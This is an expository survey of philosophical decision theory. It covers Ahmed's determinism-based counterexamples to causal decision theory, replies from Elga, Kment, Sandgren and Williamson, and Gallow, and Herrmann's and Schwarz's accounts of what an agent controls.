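He first describes P as the proposition that yesterday's state of the world was such as to cause Suzie to take Bet 2 now. Suzie takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. In his exact version, which mentions neither causes nor bets, P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she lowers her hand. She is certain that determinism is true and that she is nevertheless free to take either bet, a combination philosophers call soft determinism.

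Bet 1 is better by $9 in both columns, and she cannot causally affect which column she is in. If p is her credence in P, CDT gives Bet 1 a score of 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1 and Bet 2 a score of p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10, so it recommends Bet 1 whatever p is. But P is true exactly when she takes Bet 2, so she is certain to lose $1 if she takes Bet 1 and certain to win $1 if she takes Bet 2. EDT therefore scores the bets at −1 and 1, and recommends Bet 2.

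Ahmed thinks Bet 2 is obviously right. A bookmaker could take a dollar from a CDT agent every time she agreed to play. Everyone he tried the example on, in seminars and pubs, preferred Bet 2. This included defenders of CDT, who denied that their theory recommends Bet 1.

Ahmed acknowledges that the case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is never wrong. He replies that people's intuitions about Newcomb's problem are divided, and that few sensible people believe in such a predictor, while many believe in soft determinism. The cases also differ in what the loser can say afterwards. A two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 can say that she would have had nothing if she had taken one box. If the predictor is fallible, that outcome would only have required a mistaken prediction. Suzie can say that Bet 2 would have cost her $10, but a law of nature would have had to fail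 for her to take Bet 2 after a past that determined her to take Bet 1.

Lewis's account of counterfactuals allows this. To work out what would have happened if Nixon had pressed the button on his washing machine, we consider a world just like ours until shortly before that time. Then a neuron fires in his brain that did not actually fire, and everything afterwards follows the usual laws. If determinism is true, the firing is a small "miracle", because it violates the actual laws. The change comes far too late to affect 10 million BC, so whether P is true would not have depended on which bet Suzie took. On this account, Bet 1 wins $10 only in worlds where a miracle occurs. Ahmed concludes that taking it amounts to betting $1 at 10 to 1 that the laws will fail in the next five minutes, although Suzie is certain that they won't.

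### A bet on the laws

Ahmed, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, pairs this case with another, called Betting on the Laws. The agent is highly confident of a deterministic theory L. She must endorse L or deny it, and cares only about being right, which is worth 1 to her, while being wrong is worth 0. It seems obvious that she should endorse it. On Lewis's account, however, CDT recommends denying it:

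| | L true; past leads her to endorse it | L true; past leads her to deny it | L false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorse L | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deny L | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first column, she would be right to endorse L. If she had denied it instead, a miracle would have made L false, and she would have been right again. In the second column, she is wrong to deny L, but she would also have been wrong to endorse it, because a miracle would then have made L false. In the third column, only denying L is right. Suppose her credence in L is 0.9 and she thinks she is equally likely to endorse or deny it whether or not it is true. Endorsing L then scores 0.45 and denying it scores 0.55.

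Both of Ahmed's cases target the account on which, if an agent had chosen differently, the past would have been the same and the laws would have been violated. McNamara (2024), in *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism*, describes two options. If anything in the present were different, either the laws would be violated or the distant past would be different. On the second option, if you had blinked once more than you did while reading this sentence, the laws would still have held and the whole history before the blink would have been slightly different. Dorr, in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, uses a similar example to set out the puzzle, and defends the second option. On that option, CDT gives the answers Ahmed wants. If Suzie had taken Bet 2, the past would have been one that led her to take it, so she would have won $1. The theory L would have been true whether or not she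 endorsed it, so endorsing it would have been right.

Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* gives a counterexample to this version too. The payoffs are the same as in Suzie's bet, but the bet is now on the proposition that the *actual* past, together with whatever laws hold, determines that she does not raise her arm. If the laws would have been the same whatever she did, the proposition's truth value would have been the same too, and raising her arm dominates. Yet she is again certain to lose $1 if she raises it and to win $1 if she doesn't. So CDT gives bad advice about one of these bets whether it lets the past vary or the laws.

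Philosophers also disagree about whether a theory that lets the past vary is still CDT. Schwarz reports in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* that Ahmed objects to relying on a kind of counterfactual dependence that is not causal. Hedden (2023), in *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, accepts the distinction between counterfactual and causal dependence and prefers counterfactuals to causes. He holds that if determinism is true, either the past or the laws depend counterfactually on what the agent does, although she causes neither to be different. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, replies that the earliest versions of CDT used counterfactuals and hardly mentioned causation.

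Kment gives an example that supports Hedden's preference. You and Mary each have a button that will improve the world, but only the first press has any effect, and Mary is certain to press hers tonight. If you press yours first, you will cause the improvement, but you have no reason to do so, since the world will improve anyway. Counterfactuals give the right answer here, whereas a rule of causing good outcomes does not. But the example doesn't settle whether the past or the laws depend on Suzie's act. If the past does, Hedden's kind of theory recommends Bet 2. If the laws do, it recommends Bet 1, and it also recommends denying a theory that one firmly believes.

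Some philosophers might go further and say that Suzie does cause the past to be as it was. On the agency theory of causation, defended by Peter Menzies and Huw Price, one thing causes another if the two remain correlated when a free agent directly controls the first. Suzie's act and P meet this condition. Ahmed objects that everything we do would then cause each of the past events that determined it, and he doubts that a theory with this result is about causation at all. Bales is sympathetic to a parallel claim about the laws. That claim is easier to accept if laws only summarize what happens, since Suzie's act is one of the things they summarize.

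In *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, Gallow (2022) wants it to be true that if an agent had chosen differently, no law would have been violated and the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. Schwarz is not convinced, as he explains in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*. If determinism holds, no possible world in which the agent chooses differently both preserves the initial conditions and obeys the laws, so a theory that accepts both claims cannot evaluate them together at such a world.

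One proposal in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, by Timothy Luke Williamson and Alexander Sandgren, evaluates these conditionals at impossible worlds, where the past and the laws are as they actually are but the agent acts differently. L is then true whatever she does, so she should endorse it. But P would also be the same whichever bet Suzie took, so with this change alone, CDT still recommends Bet 1.

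### Elga's proof

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that the difficulty does not depend on any particular account of counterfactuals. EDT and the usual versions of CDT score an act by averaging the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credences on the supposition that she does the act. They differ only in what they mean by supposing something. Elga calls such theories suppositional and tests them on two problems.

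In both problems, the agent can raise her hand or keep it down, and has a credence above one half in a deterministic theory D. In the first, she endorses D by raising her hand and denies it by keeping it down, and she cares only about being right. In the second, she very much wants a proposition H to be true, and slightly prefers to keep her hand down. H is the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand. She cannot affect the state of the world in 1900, so keeping her hand down dominates, just as two-boxing does. Elga thinks a defender of CDT will want to endorse D in the first problem and keep her hand down in the second.

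No suppositional theory can recommend both in all such cases. Let h be the probability of H on the supposition that she raises her hand. To recommend keeping it down however much she values H, a theory must give H a probability of at least h on the supposition that she keeps it down. But D and H together entail that she raises her hand, so if she keeps it down and H is true, D must be false. On the supposition that she keeps it down, then, D is false with a probability of at least h. On the supposition that she raises it, D can be true only if H is true, so D has a probability of at most h. Denying D is therefore at least as likely to be right as endorsing it, and the theory cannot recommend endorsing it.

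Elga also shows that an agent who thinks D more likely than not can't keep her credences in both H and D the same whichever act she supposes. If her hand is down, H and D can't both be true, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. If her hand is up, D can't be true while H is false, so the probabilities of D and of H's being false also add up to at most 1. If her credences are the same in both cases, adding the two limits shows that her credence in D is at most one half. An agent with a higher credence in D therefore can't follow CDT's instruction to hold fixed what she can't affect.

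Elga doesn't decide which assumption to give up, and says he wishes he did not have to. He considers holding the laws fixed in the first problem and the past fixed in the second, but then we need a rule for decisions that combine the two problems. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2024) disputes Elga's assumption that a CDT agent must use causal supposition, starting from the same credences, in both problems. She treats laws as predictors and uses the fact that CDT's scores can change as the agent's credences about her own act change, as in Death in Damascus.

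### Are these real decisions?

A defender of CDT might instead deny that Suzie has a choice. If the past and the laws have settled what she will do, only one of the bets is open to her, and decision theory does not apply to her case.

Joyce made a related reply in a 2016 review of Ahmed's book. Kment considers it for an agent who is highly confident, but not certain, that a deterministic theory is true. If the theory is true, according to Joyce, she is not really facing a choice. She should therefore evaluate her options on the assumption that the theory is false, in which case any combination of act and past is possible and Bet 1 is better. (Elga describes Joyce's position as more nuanced, and takes him to deny that this is a genuine Newcomb problem, not that it is a genuine decision.)

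Kment objects that the past might determine an act by determining that the agent makes a genuine decision to do it. He also gives an example in which Joyce's reasoning would be very expensive. A bet on determinism wins $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing otherwise. A bet on indeterminism loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 otherwise. By Joyce's reasoning, someone almost certain of determinism should ignore that possibility and bet on indeterminism to win a dollar. The example is effective because nearly all the money is at stake in the possibility where she supposedly has no choice.

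Ahmed also objects more generally that if CDT applies only to choices that nothing has determined, then any evidence for determinism is evidence that CDT does not apply to us. We would still have to make decisions, and we would need another theory of how to make them.

He also thinks that giving up determinism would not save CDT. Suppose Q describes the distant past, and the laws make Q 80% likely to be true if Suzie takes Bet 2 and 80% likely to be false if she takes Bet 1. Bet 1 now wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 otherwise, while Bet 2 wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 otherwise. Bet 1 is better by $2 either way, but people who take it lose 20 cents on average, while people who take Bet 2 gain 20 cents. This version is less persuasive than the original because the laws now allow all four combinations of bet and outcome. That makes it an ordinary Newcomb problem with an 80% accurate predictor,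 and a two-boxer can defend Bet 1 in the usual way.

### Leaving out what cannot happen

Another reply is to delete the impossible cells. Suzie knows that she can't win or lose $10, so the table should perhaps show only a loss of $1 for Bet 1 and a gain of $1 for Bet 2. Ahmed answers that standard CDT doesn't allow this. Before she decides, Suzie has some credence in P, and CDT uses that same credence to evaluate both bets, so a whole column can be left out of the calculation but a single cell can't.

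*Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson, 2020) changes the theory so that it can. In the paper's example, Simone is 99% confident of a proposition about the past. She can accept a bet that wins her a car worth $10,000 if the proposition is true and loses her $10 if it is false. She also knows that if it is true, the past and the laws determine that she will not accept. Under CDT, accepting is worth almost $9,900. But she can accept without violating the laws only if the proposition is false, in which case she loses $10.

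Selective Causal Decision Theory has three steps. The agent first strikes out every combination of an act and a state that she knows would violate the laws. For each act, she then conditionalizes her credences on the states that remain. Finally, she uses these new credences to calculate the act's expected utility. For Simone, accepting scores −10 and refusing scores 0, so she refuses. For Suzie, Bet 1 scores −1 and Bet 2 scores 1, so she takes Bet 2. In Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor, the agent does not know of any particular combination that it would violate the laws, even if she believes in determinism, so she strikes out nothing and takes both boxes.

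Sandgren and Williamson argue that this keeps what was right about CDT. It may be true that Simone would win a car if she accepted, but she has no reason to act on this, because she knows she won't win one unless the laws are violated.

Kment shows that knowing which outcomes are impossible is not always enough. Suppose that yesterday someone tossed a coin with a 60% chance of landing tails, and the agent has not seen the result. If she raises her arm, she wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. If she doesn't raise it, she wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Raising her arm means that P is false, so she wins only if the coin landed heads, which has a probability of 0.4. Keeping it down means that P is true, so she wins if the coin landed tails, which has a probability of 0.6. But either act can lead to winning or losing without violating any law, so Kment argues that the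 selective theory drops neither outcome and, like CDT, recommends that she raise her arm. The theory also can't handle Betting on the Laws without either impossible worlds or the claim that the case is not a genuine decision.

### Kment's combination of EDT and CDT

Kment's own theory starts from the facts that the agent's decision does not causally affect, which he calls the unaffected facts. They include the laws and, unless causes can work backwards in time, the past. On his theory, the agent should hold these facts fixed and assess each act on the assumption that it is compatible with them. To assess Bet 1, Suzie assumes that the past and the laws allow her to take it. Given determinism, they then determine that she takes it, so P is false and she loses $1. By the same reasoning, Bet 2 wins $1.

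The argument for this rule is that she would do well to defer to someone who shared her values and knew all the unaffected facts. That person could tell her what would follow from any act the facts allowed, but could not assign a value to an act the facts ruled out. So she should estimate how good an act would be on the assumption that the facts allow it.

The resulting score is a mixture of EDT's and CDT's:

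W(A) = P(F | A is allowed) × V(A | F) + P(not F | A is allowed) × U(A | not F)

F is the proposition that the unaffected facts settle whether the agent does A, and "A is allowed" means that those facts are compatible with her doing A. V is EDT's score and U is CDT's. An agent who is certain that the facts settle her act should follow EDT, while one who is certain that they do not should follow CDT. Kment takes no position on whether the first agent is free.

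Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two, and the predictor is right 99% of the time whether or not the facts settle her choice. If she is certain that they settle it, one-boxing scores 990,000 and two-boxing 11,000, which are EDT's figures. If she is certain that they do not, one-boxing scores 500,000 and two-boxing 501,000. The first gap is so much larger that EDT's figures need a weight of only about 0.001 for one-boxing to score higher overall, which corresponds to a credence of about 0.002 that the facts settle her choice. On Kment's theory, almost anyone who takes determinism seriously should therefore take one box. On the selective theory, the same person should take both, because she doesn't know which outcomes would violate the laws.

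Kment considers the objection that a tiny change in belief can have a very large effect. If the agent is certain that the unaffected facts give one of her acts a 99.99% chance but do not settle her choice, she should take both boxes. If she becomes certain that they settle it, the scores jump to 990,000 and 11,000. Kment replies that we should expect this jump because her credence about the money, given that an act is allowed, also jumps. If her choice is not settled, both acts are allowed, so assuming that one of them is allowed adds no information. If it is settled, only the act she will actually do is allowed. This reply explains the jump but gives someone who finds it implausible little reason to accept it.

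The theory has another surprising result, which Kment accepts. A random device has made exactly one of three messages true:

| | Probability | Is L true? | What she will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First message | 0.6 | yes | determined to deny L |
| Second message | 0.1 | yes | determined to endorse L |
| Third message | 0.3 | no | 1/7 chance of endorsing L |

She is 70% confident of L. The first message rules out endorsing L, so given that endorsing it is allowed, the probability of L is 0.1/0.4, or one quarter. The second rules out denying L, so given that denying it is allowed, the probability that L is false is 0.3/0.9, or one third. Kment concludes that she should deny L. According to EDT, she should endorse L, because 70% of those who endorse it are right, compared with 30% of those who deny it. An argument from success rates helped discredit CDT in Suzie's case, and a weaker version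 of it counts against Kment here.

### Knowing the future because it will happen

Suzie knows that her act will match the past, but nobody has told her anything that depends on what she will do. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow discusses agents who have been told such things. He defines foreknowledge as knowledge of the future that is caused by future events. An ordinary forecast of snow next winter does not count, because the snow does not cause the forecast. Gallow imagines an oracle, perhaps a time traveller, who perceives the future much as other people perceive the present. Lewis considered such cases "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems", but Gallow argues that they raise no new problem for CDT.

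Gallow begins with an ordinary prediction. You can take the left box or the right box, and both contain the same amount. If a predictor who is certainly accurate forecast "left", each holds $100, and if the forecast was "right", each holds $10. An EDT agent values the left box at $100 and the right at $10, so would pay up to $90 to take the left one instead. A friend who could see into both boxes would think this a waste, because they hold the same amount. He thinks the left box seems better only because you control what it is rational for you to *believe* is in the boxes, which is easy to confuse with controlling what is in them.

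Suppose that Santa has left a toy for one of two sisters and a lump of coal for the other. One of the sisters has a decorative sticker to put on either gift, which makes no difference to who opens which. The oracle tells her that the gift on which she will put the sticker contains the toy. If she wants the toy, EDT recommends putting the sticker on her own gift, because she is certain that if she does, the toy will be hers. The philosopher Roberts agrees that this is a rational way to get the toy, and infers that putting the sticker on her gift would cause Santa to have given her the toy.

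Gallow denies that the agent would get herself the toy by putting the sticker on her own gift. The oracle said what it did partly because of where the sticker was going to be, so its words are an effect of her choice, even though she heard them before she chose. She should not hold the effects of her choice fixed when she considers choosing differently. Suppose that the toy is in fact in her gift and she puts the sticker there. If she had put the sticker on her sister's gift instead, the toy would still have been in her own, and what the oracle told her would have been false.

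On Gallow's account, then, an agent may hold fixed where Santa put the toy, even though she doesn't know where it is, but she may not hold fixed what the oracle told her, even though she knows it. Her choice usually has no causal influence on past events, but it does influence an oracle's announcement. The same principle applies to a case that Sandgren and Williamson leave open, in which an oracle tells someone that she will not survive tomorrow's battle. They suggest that she might disregard outcomes in which she survives. But if she could save herself by staying at home, the announcement depends on her choice, and by Gallow's reasoning she should not treat her death as settled.

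Kment's theory matches Gallow's view about the sticker only if the agent is certain that facts she cannot influence do not settle her choice. The oracle's announcement is not one of those facts, since her decision helps to cause it. But if she is certain that such facts do settle her choice, Kment's theory implies that she should follow EDT and put the sticker on her own gift.

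## Can what an agent controls be derived from its own beliefs and desires?

Whoever posed each problem so far also listed the acts. Savage's agent ranks all possible acts and picks the highest-ranked one available, but his theory doesn't represent how she knows which are available. Jeffrey defined an act as a proposition that the agent can make true if she pleases, and left it to the person applying the theory to say which propositions those are. Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, tries to identify these propositions from the agent's own credences and desires. If this works, nobody has to separate acts from states in advance.

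### Acts and states in one algebra

Herrmann builds on Jeffrey's theory, now known as the Jeffrey–Bolker framework because the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied much of the mathematics. Its only objects are propositions. They form an algebra, which means that the agent can negate any of them or join them with "and" and "or", and the result is another proposition in the collection. "She takes an umbrella", "it rains" and "she takes an umbrella and it rains" all belong to it. One probability function covers them all, and so does one measure of value, which Jeffrey called desirability. This is the V of EDT:

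V(A) = v(A) / P(A)

To find v(A), multiply the probability of each possibility in which A is true by its utility, and add up the results. Suppose an agent is as likely to take an umbrella as not, and the chance of rain is 0.4 either way:

| | Probability | Utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes it, rain | 0.2 | 5 | 1 |
| Takes it, dry | 0.3 | 8 | 2.4 |
| Leaves it, rain | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves it, dry | 0.3 | 10 | 3 |

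Taking the umbrella has a desirability of 3.4/0.5 = 6.8, and leaving it has a desirability of 3/0.5 = 6. Her credence that she will take it appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out, so taking it would have a desirability of 6.8 for any credence above zero. The weather also has a desirability, which is 5.4/0.6 = 9 for a dry day and 1/0.4 = 2.5 for rain, whereas Savage's theory gives states no value of their own.

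Bolker proved a representation theorem like Savage's. If an agent's preferences among propositions satisfy certain conditions, some P and v exist such that she prefers A to B exactly when V(A) is higher than V(B). One condition, averaging, requires that if two propositions cannot both be true, "one or the other" ranks between them. Another, impartiality, concerns a test in which the agent compares two incompatible propositions that she likes equally, after joining each by "or" to a third that she likes more. She prefers the combination containing the less probable of the two, because the third proposition then has more weight. If she is indifferent between the combinations, the two propositions are equally probable, and impartiality requires her to remain indifferent whichever third proposition she uses. More than one pair of P and v can fit the same preferences, so Herrmann assumes further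 conditions that make the probabilities unique.

### Two requirements

Herrmann judges theories by two requirements. *Richness* requires the model to represent everything the agent reasons about, including herself, and to treat her beliefs about herself like any others. *Austerity* requires it to contain nothing that she is certain cannot happen. What counts as possible depends on her own view of the world, so someone who believes in angels may have angels in her model. The requirements are meant to describe an agent who sees herself as part of nature, which AI researchers call an embedded agent.

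Savage's theory fails the first requirement in two ways. It gives the agent no credences about her own acts, and it omits her reasoning about which acts are available. That reasoning can matter because learning that she can do something may change her beliefs about the rest of the world.

It fails the second because Savage requires the agent to rank every function from states to outcomes as if it were an act. With 10 states and 10 outcomes, there are 10¹⁰, or 10 billion, such functions. Savage needs the whole ranking to infer her credences and utilities, but many of the acts make no sense to her. Jeffrey, criticizing the same feature in Ramsey's theory, gave the example of an act that leads to nuclear war next week if a coin lands heads and to fine weather if it lands tails. To take this act seriously, she would have to believe that tossing a coin could start a war. Her credences about war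 and weather would then no longer be the ones the ranking was supposed to measure.

A Jeffrey–Bolker agent ranks only logical combinations, such as "there will be war or fine weather". This changes which preferences are rational. Suppose she would rather receive a billion dollars in the mail than have fine weather. In Savage's theory, she must then prefer "war if heads, a billion dollars if tails" to "war if heads, fine weather if tails". But she can reasonably prefer "war or fine weather" to "war or a billion dollars". Suppose no two of these outcomes can happen together, and her credence is 0.001 in war, 0.5 in fine weather and one in a million in the money. The probability of war is then about 0.2% given "war or fine weather" and 99.9% given "war or a billion dollars".

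A defender of Savage could stretch his terms. The mathematics allows a state to describe the agent's own beliefs and decisions, and an "act" can be anything she can rank. This would help with richness, although a state still could not specify the act she is choosing. It would also make the failure of austerity worse, since each new state multiplies the functions she has to rank. If the states describe her decisions, there will be an act on which deciding to stay at home leads to nuclear war. The Jeffrey–Bolker framework is also demanding, because it requires that any possible proposition can be divided into more specific ones without end. No real person's thoughts are so fine-grained, though Herrmann is describing an ideal reasoner, and she can draw finer distinctions without having to believe that a coin could start a war.

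Austerity also seems to rule out useful counterfactuals. People often learn by considering things they know did not happen. Suppose someone enters room A, finds it empty, and then discovers that room B contained $100. She thinks, "I would have been richer if I had gone into B." Herrmann replies that the useful part of this thought is about the future. If she will face more pairs of rooms, and the location of the money this time is a clue to where it will be next time, she has learned something about which room to try.

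This reply works for choices that recur. It does not help the two-boxer who says she would have left with nothing if she had taken one box, because she is defending a choice she may never face again. Austerity still leaves room for CDT. Before the agent decides, each of her acts has a positive probability, and in the version of CDT that Joyce developed within Jeffrey's framework, she considers what would happen only on suppositions with positive probability.

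By these standards Jeffrey's theory is much better than Savage's, but Herrmann thinks it still lacks something. In the umbrella example, the most desirable of the propositions considered is that the day will be dry. If the agent could make any of them true, she would choose that one. She can't control the weather, but neither her credences nor her desirabilities in the table show this. Someone has to add that taking the umbrella is an option and that good weather is not.

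### Letting probability follow desirability

Herrmann's solution is to look at how an agent's credences would change as she learned more. If she learns that a friend needs to borrow an umbrella, taking it becomes more desirable, and she becomes more confident that she will take it. If she learns that her garden is dying of drought, rain becomes more desirable but no more likely. Under his proposal, which he calls desirability tracking, an agent takes herself to control a partition if her probabilities for its members follow their desirabilities.

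To state this exactly, let L(E) be the event that she learns E, and nothing else, before she acts. L(E) is different from E, because E can be true without her finding out. E can also be trivial, in which case L(E) is the event that she learns nothing. A partition is *strongly* desirability tracking if, for each member A, there is some E that she might learn such that

1. V(A | E) > V(B | E) for every other member B, and
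2. P(A | L(E)) = 1.

Each member of the partition must be one that could turn out to be the best, and whenever the agent learns something that makes a member the best, she must be certain to bring it about.

In Herrmann's example, the titan Hyperion is deciding whether to fight the young god Apollo. The prophetess Phoebe may tell him whether Apollo's sister Artemis will join in. Suppose that fighting is worth 10 to Hyperion if Apollo is alone and −10 if Artemis joins, while not fighting is worth 5 either way. His credence that she will join is 0.2. Phoebe speaks only to warn him, and if Artemis is going to join, there is an even chance that she will do so. Without a warning he will fight, and with one he won't:

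| | Probability | What he does | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo alone, no warning | 0.8 | fights | 10 |
| Artemis joins, no warning | 0.1 | fights | −10 |
| Artemis joins, warning | 0.1 | does not fight | 5 |

If Hyperion learns nothing, E is trivial, and the desirabilities are the ones he starts with, (8 − 1)/0.9, or about 7.8, for fighting and 5 for not fighting, so he is certain to fight. If he learns that Artemis will join, the desirabilities are −10 for fighting and 5 for not fighting, so he is certain not to fight. "Fights" and "does not fight" therefore form a strongly tracking partition, but "Artemis joins" and "Apollo is alone" do not. Hyperion would rather Apollo were alone, but he is only 89% confident of this when he hears nothing, and nothing he might learn would make him prefer that Artemis joined.

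Hyperion does exactly one thing in each possible world. Herrmann understands control as a pattern in how an agent's credences are spread over many worlds, not as a fact about any single world. An agent who is certain that determinism is true can therefore satisfy the condition for control too, provided that she doesn't yet know what she will learn.

The *weak* version covers agents who can only try to do something. It keeps the first condition and replaces the second with two others:

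2. P(A | L(E)) > P(A | E), and
3. P(B | L(E)) ≤ P(B | E) for every other member B.

As before, if something she might learn makes a member the best, learning it must also make that member more probable in this way. Herrmann uses P(A | E) for the comparison, not P(A), to isolate the effect of her *learning* E, since the fact E might itself make A more or less likely. The third condition follows from the second if there are only two members. If there are three, she might make the best one more likely while shifting probability from the second-best to the worst, and end up worse off overall.

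Suppose that Hyperion fights with probability only 0.9 if he hears nothing, because he may lose his nerve. If Phoebe warns him, he avoids the fight with probability only 0.8, because Apollo may force it on him. His overall credence in fighting is then 0.83, and hearing nothing raises it to 0.9. If Artemis joins, the probability that he doesn't fight is 0.45, averaged over whether Phoebe warns him, and 0.8 if Phoebe warns him. Fighting is still more desirable at the outset, by about 7.3 to 5, so the partition is weakly tracking.

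However, the inequality in the second condition seems too strict. Suppose Phoebe might also tell Hyperion that Apollo will be alone. If she did, Hyperion would fight with probability 0.9, the same as if Apollo were alone and she said nothing. The news makes fighting the better option without making it more likely, so the partition fails the test, although Hyperion has as much control as before.

Herrmann's most general condition requires only that V(L(E)) be greater than V(E) for every E the agent might learn, so that finding out E is better than E's merely being true. In the first version of the example, Artemis's joining has a desirability of −2.5, but being warned about it has a desirability of 5. The condition doesn't mention acts, and an agent can satisfy it without being able to say how her knowledge improves matters. Herrmann admits that it does not imply control, because the agent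 might simply enjoy knowing things.

### Between the two sides on act credences

Herrmann uses desirability tracking to take a middle position on an agent's credences about her own acts. Spohn and Levi exclude these credences, which violates richness. Joyce and Hájek include them, but also hold that an act can be open to an agent even if she is certain she won't do it. Herrmann thinks this violates austerity, because it gives the agent a power she is sure she will never use.

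On Herrmann's account, in the version where Hyperion has full control, his credence that he will fight is 0.9 because he doesn't know whether Phoebe will warn him. The information that settles an agent's choice doesn't have to come from outside. Herrmann counts finishing a calculation as learning something, so a person thinking alone in a room can also be uncertain what she will do. Once she has taken everything into account, her credence in one act is 1, and Herrmann agrees with Levi that there is then nothing left to decide. Act credences describe her while she is still deliberating. They also show which propositions are acts, a use that Spohn overlooked.

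The drawback of this middle position is that there is never a moment when several acts are open to the agent and she uses reason to rule some of them out. Levi insisted on such moments above all, and he distinguished rational agents, who apply principles of choice to their own options, from rational automata, who can predict what they will choose. Herrmann accepts that his agents may only be automata in this sense. He thinks they still have the kind of agency that matters, since what they learn leads them to better results.

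The test also has odd consequences for what an agent controls. If two cups of tea are equally good and nothing an agent could learn would separate them, neither could be strictly best. Herrmann says that which cup she takes is then up to the world, because her deliberation does not influence it. Similarly, if nothing a woman could learn would make robbing a bank her best option, the test implies that she does not take herself to control whether she robs one. Most people would say that she controls this completely. Herrmann can answer that she has no decision to make, but that suggests his conditions describe when an agent has something to deliberate about, not everything she controls.

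### Is tracking enough for control?

Herrmann compares his conditions to the principle of reflection, which requires an agent's present credence to equal the credence she expects to have later. If she violates it, she doesn't regard the coming change in her beliefs as rational learning, but she could satisfy it by accident. Herrmann leaves open whether tracking is likewise only a sign of control, although he treats it as sufficient for control when he discusses act credences.

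It is not sufficient if "control" has anything like its ordinary meaning. Suppose that Hyperion has no say in whether he fights. An ally who shares his preferences and also hears Phoebe's warnings will decide whether to send him. Hyperion knows this, so his credences and utilities can be the same as in the table above. Since Herrmann's conditions depend only on his credences and utilities, they cannot distinguish this case from the original.

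A partition can also fail the strong test even though the agent controls it. In another version of the umbrella example, the agent has full control over whether she takes the umbrella. On half of the dry days, a friend tells her that it will be dry, and she leaves the umbrella at home. On all other days she hears nothing and takes it. She leaves it only when she knows that it will be dry, so leaving it has a desirability of 10, compared with 4.4/0.7, or about 6.3, for taking it. When she hears nothing, therefore, leaving the umbrella ranks higher by her initial desirabilities, yet she is certain to take it. This happens because V depends on what her act indicates about the weather.

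Herrmann considers two ways of strengthening his account. One comes from Ramsey, who wrote that a person's present choice is, for her, irrelevant to any past event. Accordingly, the test could require that her credences about the members of the partition be independent of the past. Herrmann thinks this requirement is much too restrictive. In Newcomb's problem, for example, it would imply that the agent does not control how many boxes she takes, because her choice is evidence about yesterday's forecast.

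The other is to replace conditional probabilities with causal ones, so that her learning E must *cause* A to become more likely. Hyperion then fails the test when his ally decides, because the ally hears the warning independently. Herrmann leaves open whether desirability should become causal too, but the umbrella example suggests that it should. If the chance of a dry day stays at 0.6 whatever she does, taking the umbrella scores 6.8 and leaving it scores 6, so she passes.

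The choice between the original and causal versions of the test matters for Newcomb's problem. Imagine an EDT agent and an accurate predictor who also foresees what she will learn. She will take one box unless she learns that the opaque box, if it isn't empty, contains a bill for $1,000,000 instead of the money. In that case she will take both boxes, since doing so is evidence that the opaque box is empty. She will think the predictor probably forecast one box if she learns nothing, and two boxes if she learns about the bill. In each case, that is the forecast she wants. Her credences about the forecast therefore satisfy the weak conditions, and on the original version of the test she takes herself to have some control over it. On the causal version she does not, because nothing she learns today can influence what the predictor did yesterday. Choosing between the tests therefore raises the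 same dispute over whether to read control probabilistically or causally.

Even the causal version may count too much as control. If Hyperion's ally calls off the fight because Phoebe's warning made Hyperion look afraid, the warning caused this through its effect on Hyperion, but he hasn't decided anything.

### Control through the will

*Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) defines what an agent can do in terms of the decisions available to her. A decision is available if some possible variation in her beliefs and desires would lead her to make it, and she can do something if an available decision would bring it about. Schwarz contrasts a hiker at a junction, whose turn depends on her beliefs and desires, with someone who has fallen out of a helicopter and will hit the ground whatever she wants. The definition requires a decision because some things depend on an agent's beliefs and desires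 without being under her control. For example, a change in her beliefs could make her believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but she can't believe it just by deciding to.

So if the ally chooses for him, Hyperion can't control whether he fights, since none of his own decisions would change the result. But Schwarz's definition depends on facts about how an agent works, which may differ from what she believes. A woman who has become paralysed overnight without knowing it may satisfy Herrmann's conditions for raising her arm, although in Schwarz's sense she can't raise it. Herrmann describes what an agent believes she controls, while Schwarz starts from what she does control and asks how to represent it from her point of view.

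The second step is harder than it looks. Suppose she finds blueberries that, as far as she knows, might be poisonous tutsan berries. If "eat a blueberry" is listed as an option, the chance of poisoning given that option is close to zero, so the calculation leaves out the danger. Listing "eat a berry" instead would include it. Herrmann's weak conditions don't always prevent this mistake, since "she eats a blueberry" and "she doesn't" can also satisfy them.

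Schwarz considers the requirement that an agent be able to become certain of an option just by deciding on it. This rules out "eat a blueberry", but the options must also be specific enough to distinguish all the things she can do. Jeffrey described a marksman who adjusts his aim to the wind and his rifle, in effect choosing among thousands of slightly different positions. He would need thousands of propositions, each of which he could make certain just by deciding. Treating his options as decisions instead of bodily movements doesn't help much, because he can't identify exactly which position he has decided on. Mullen (2018) argues that an agent's options are typically decisions she is certain she can make. Schwarz doubts that people have such certainty, since someone might reasonably wonder whether she has the willpower to make a particular decision.

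Jeffrey also suggested that an option could be a set of probabilities. A robot on a floor that may be slippery might choose "move left with probability 0.8, stay put with probability 0.2". Schwarz thinks this is partly right, but it doesn't explain where the robot gets these numbers, which should change when it learns more about the floor.

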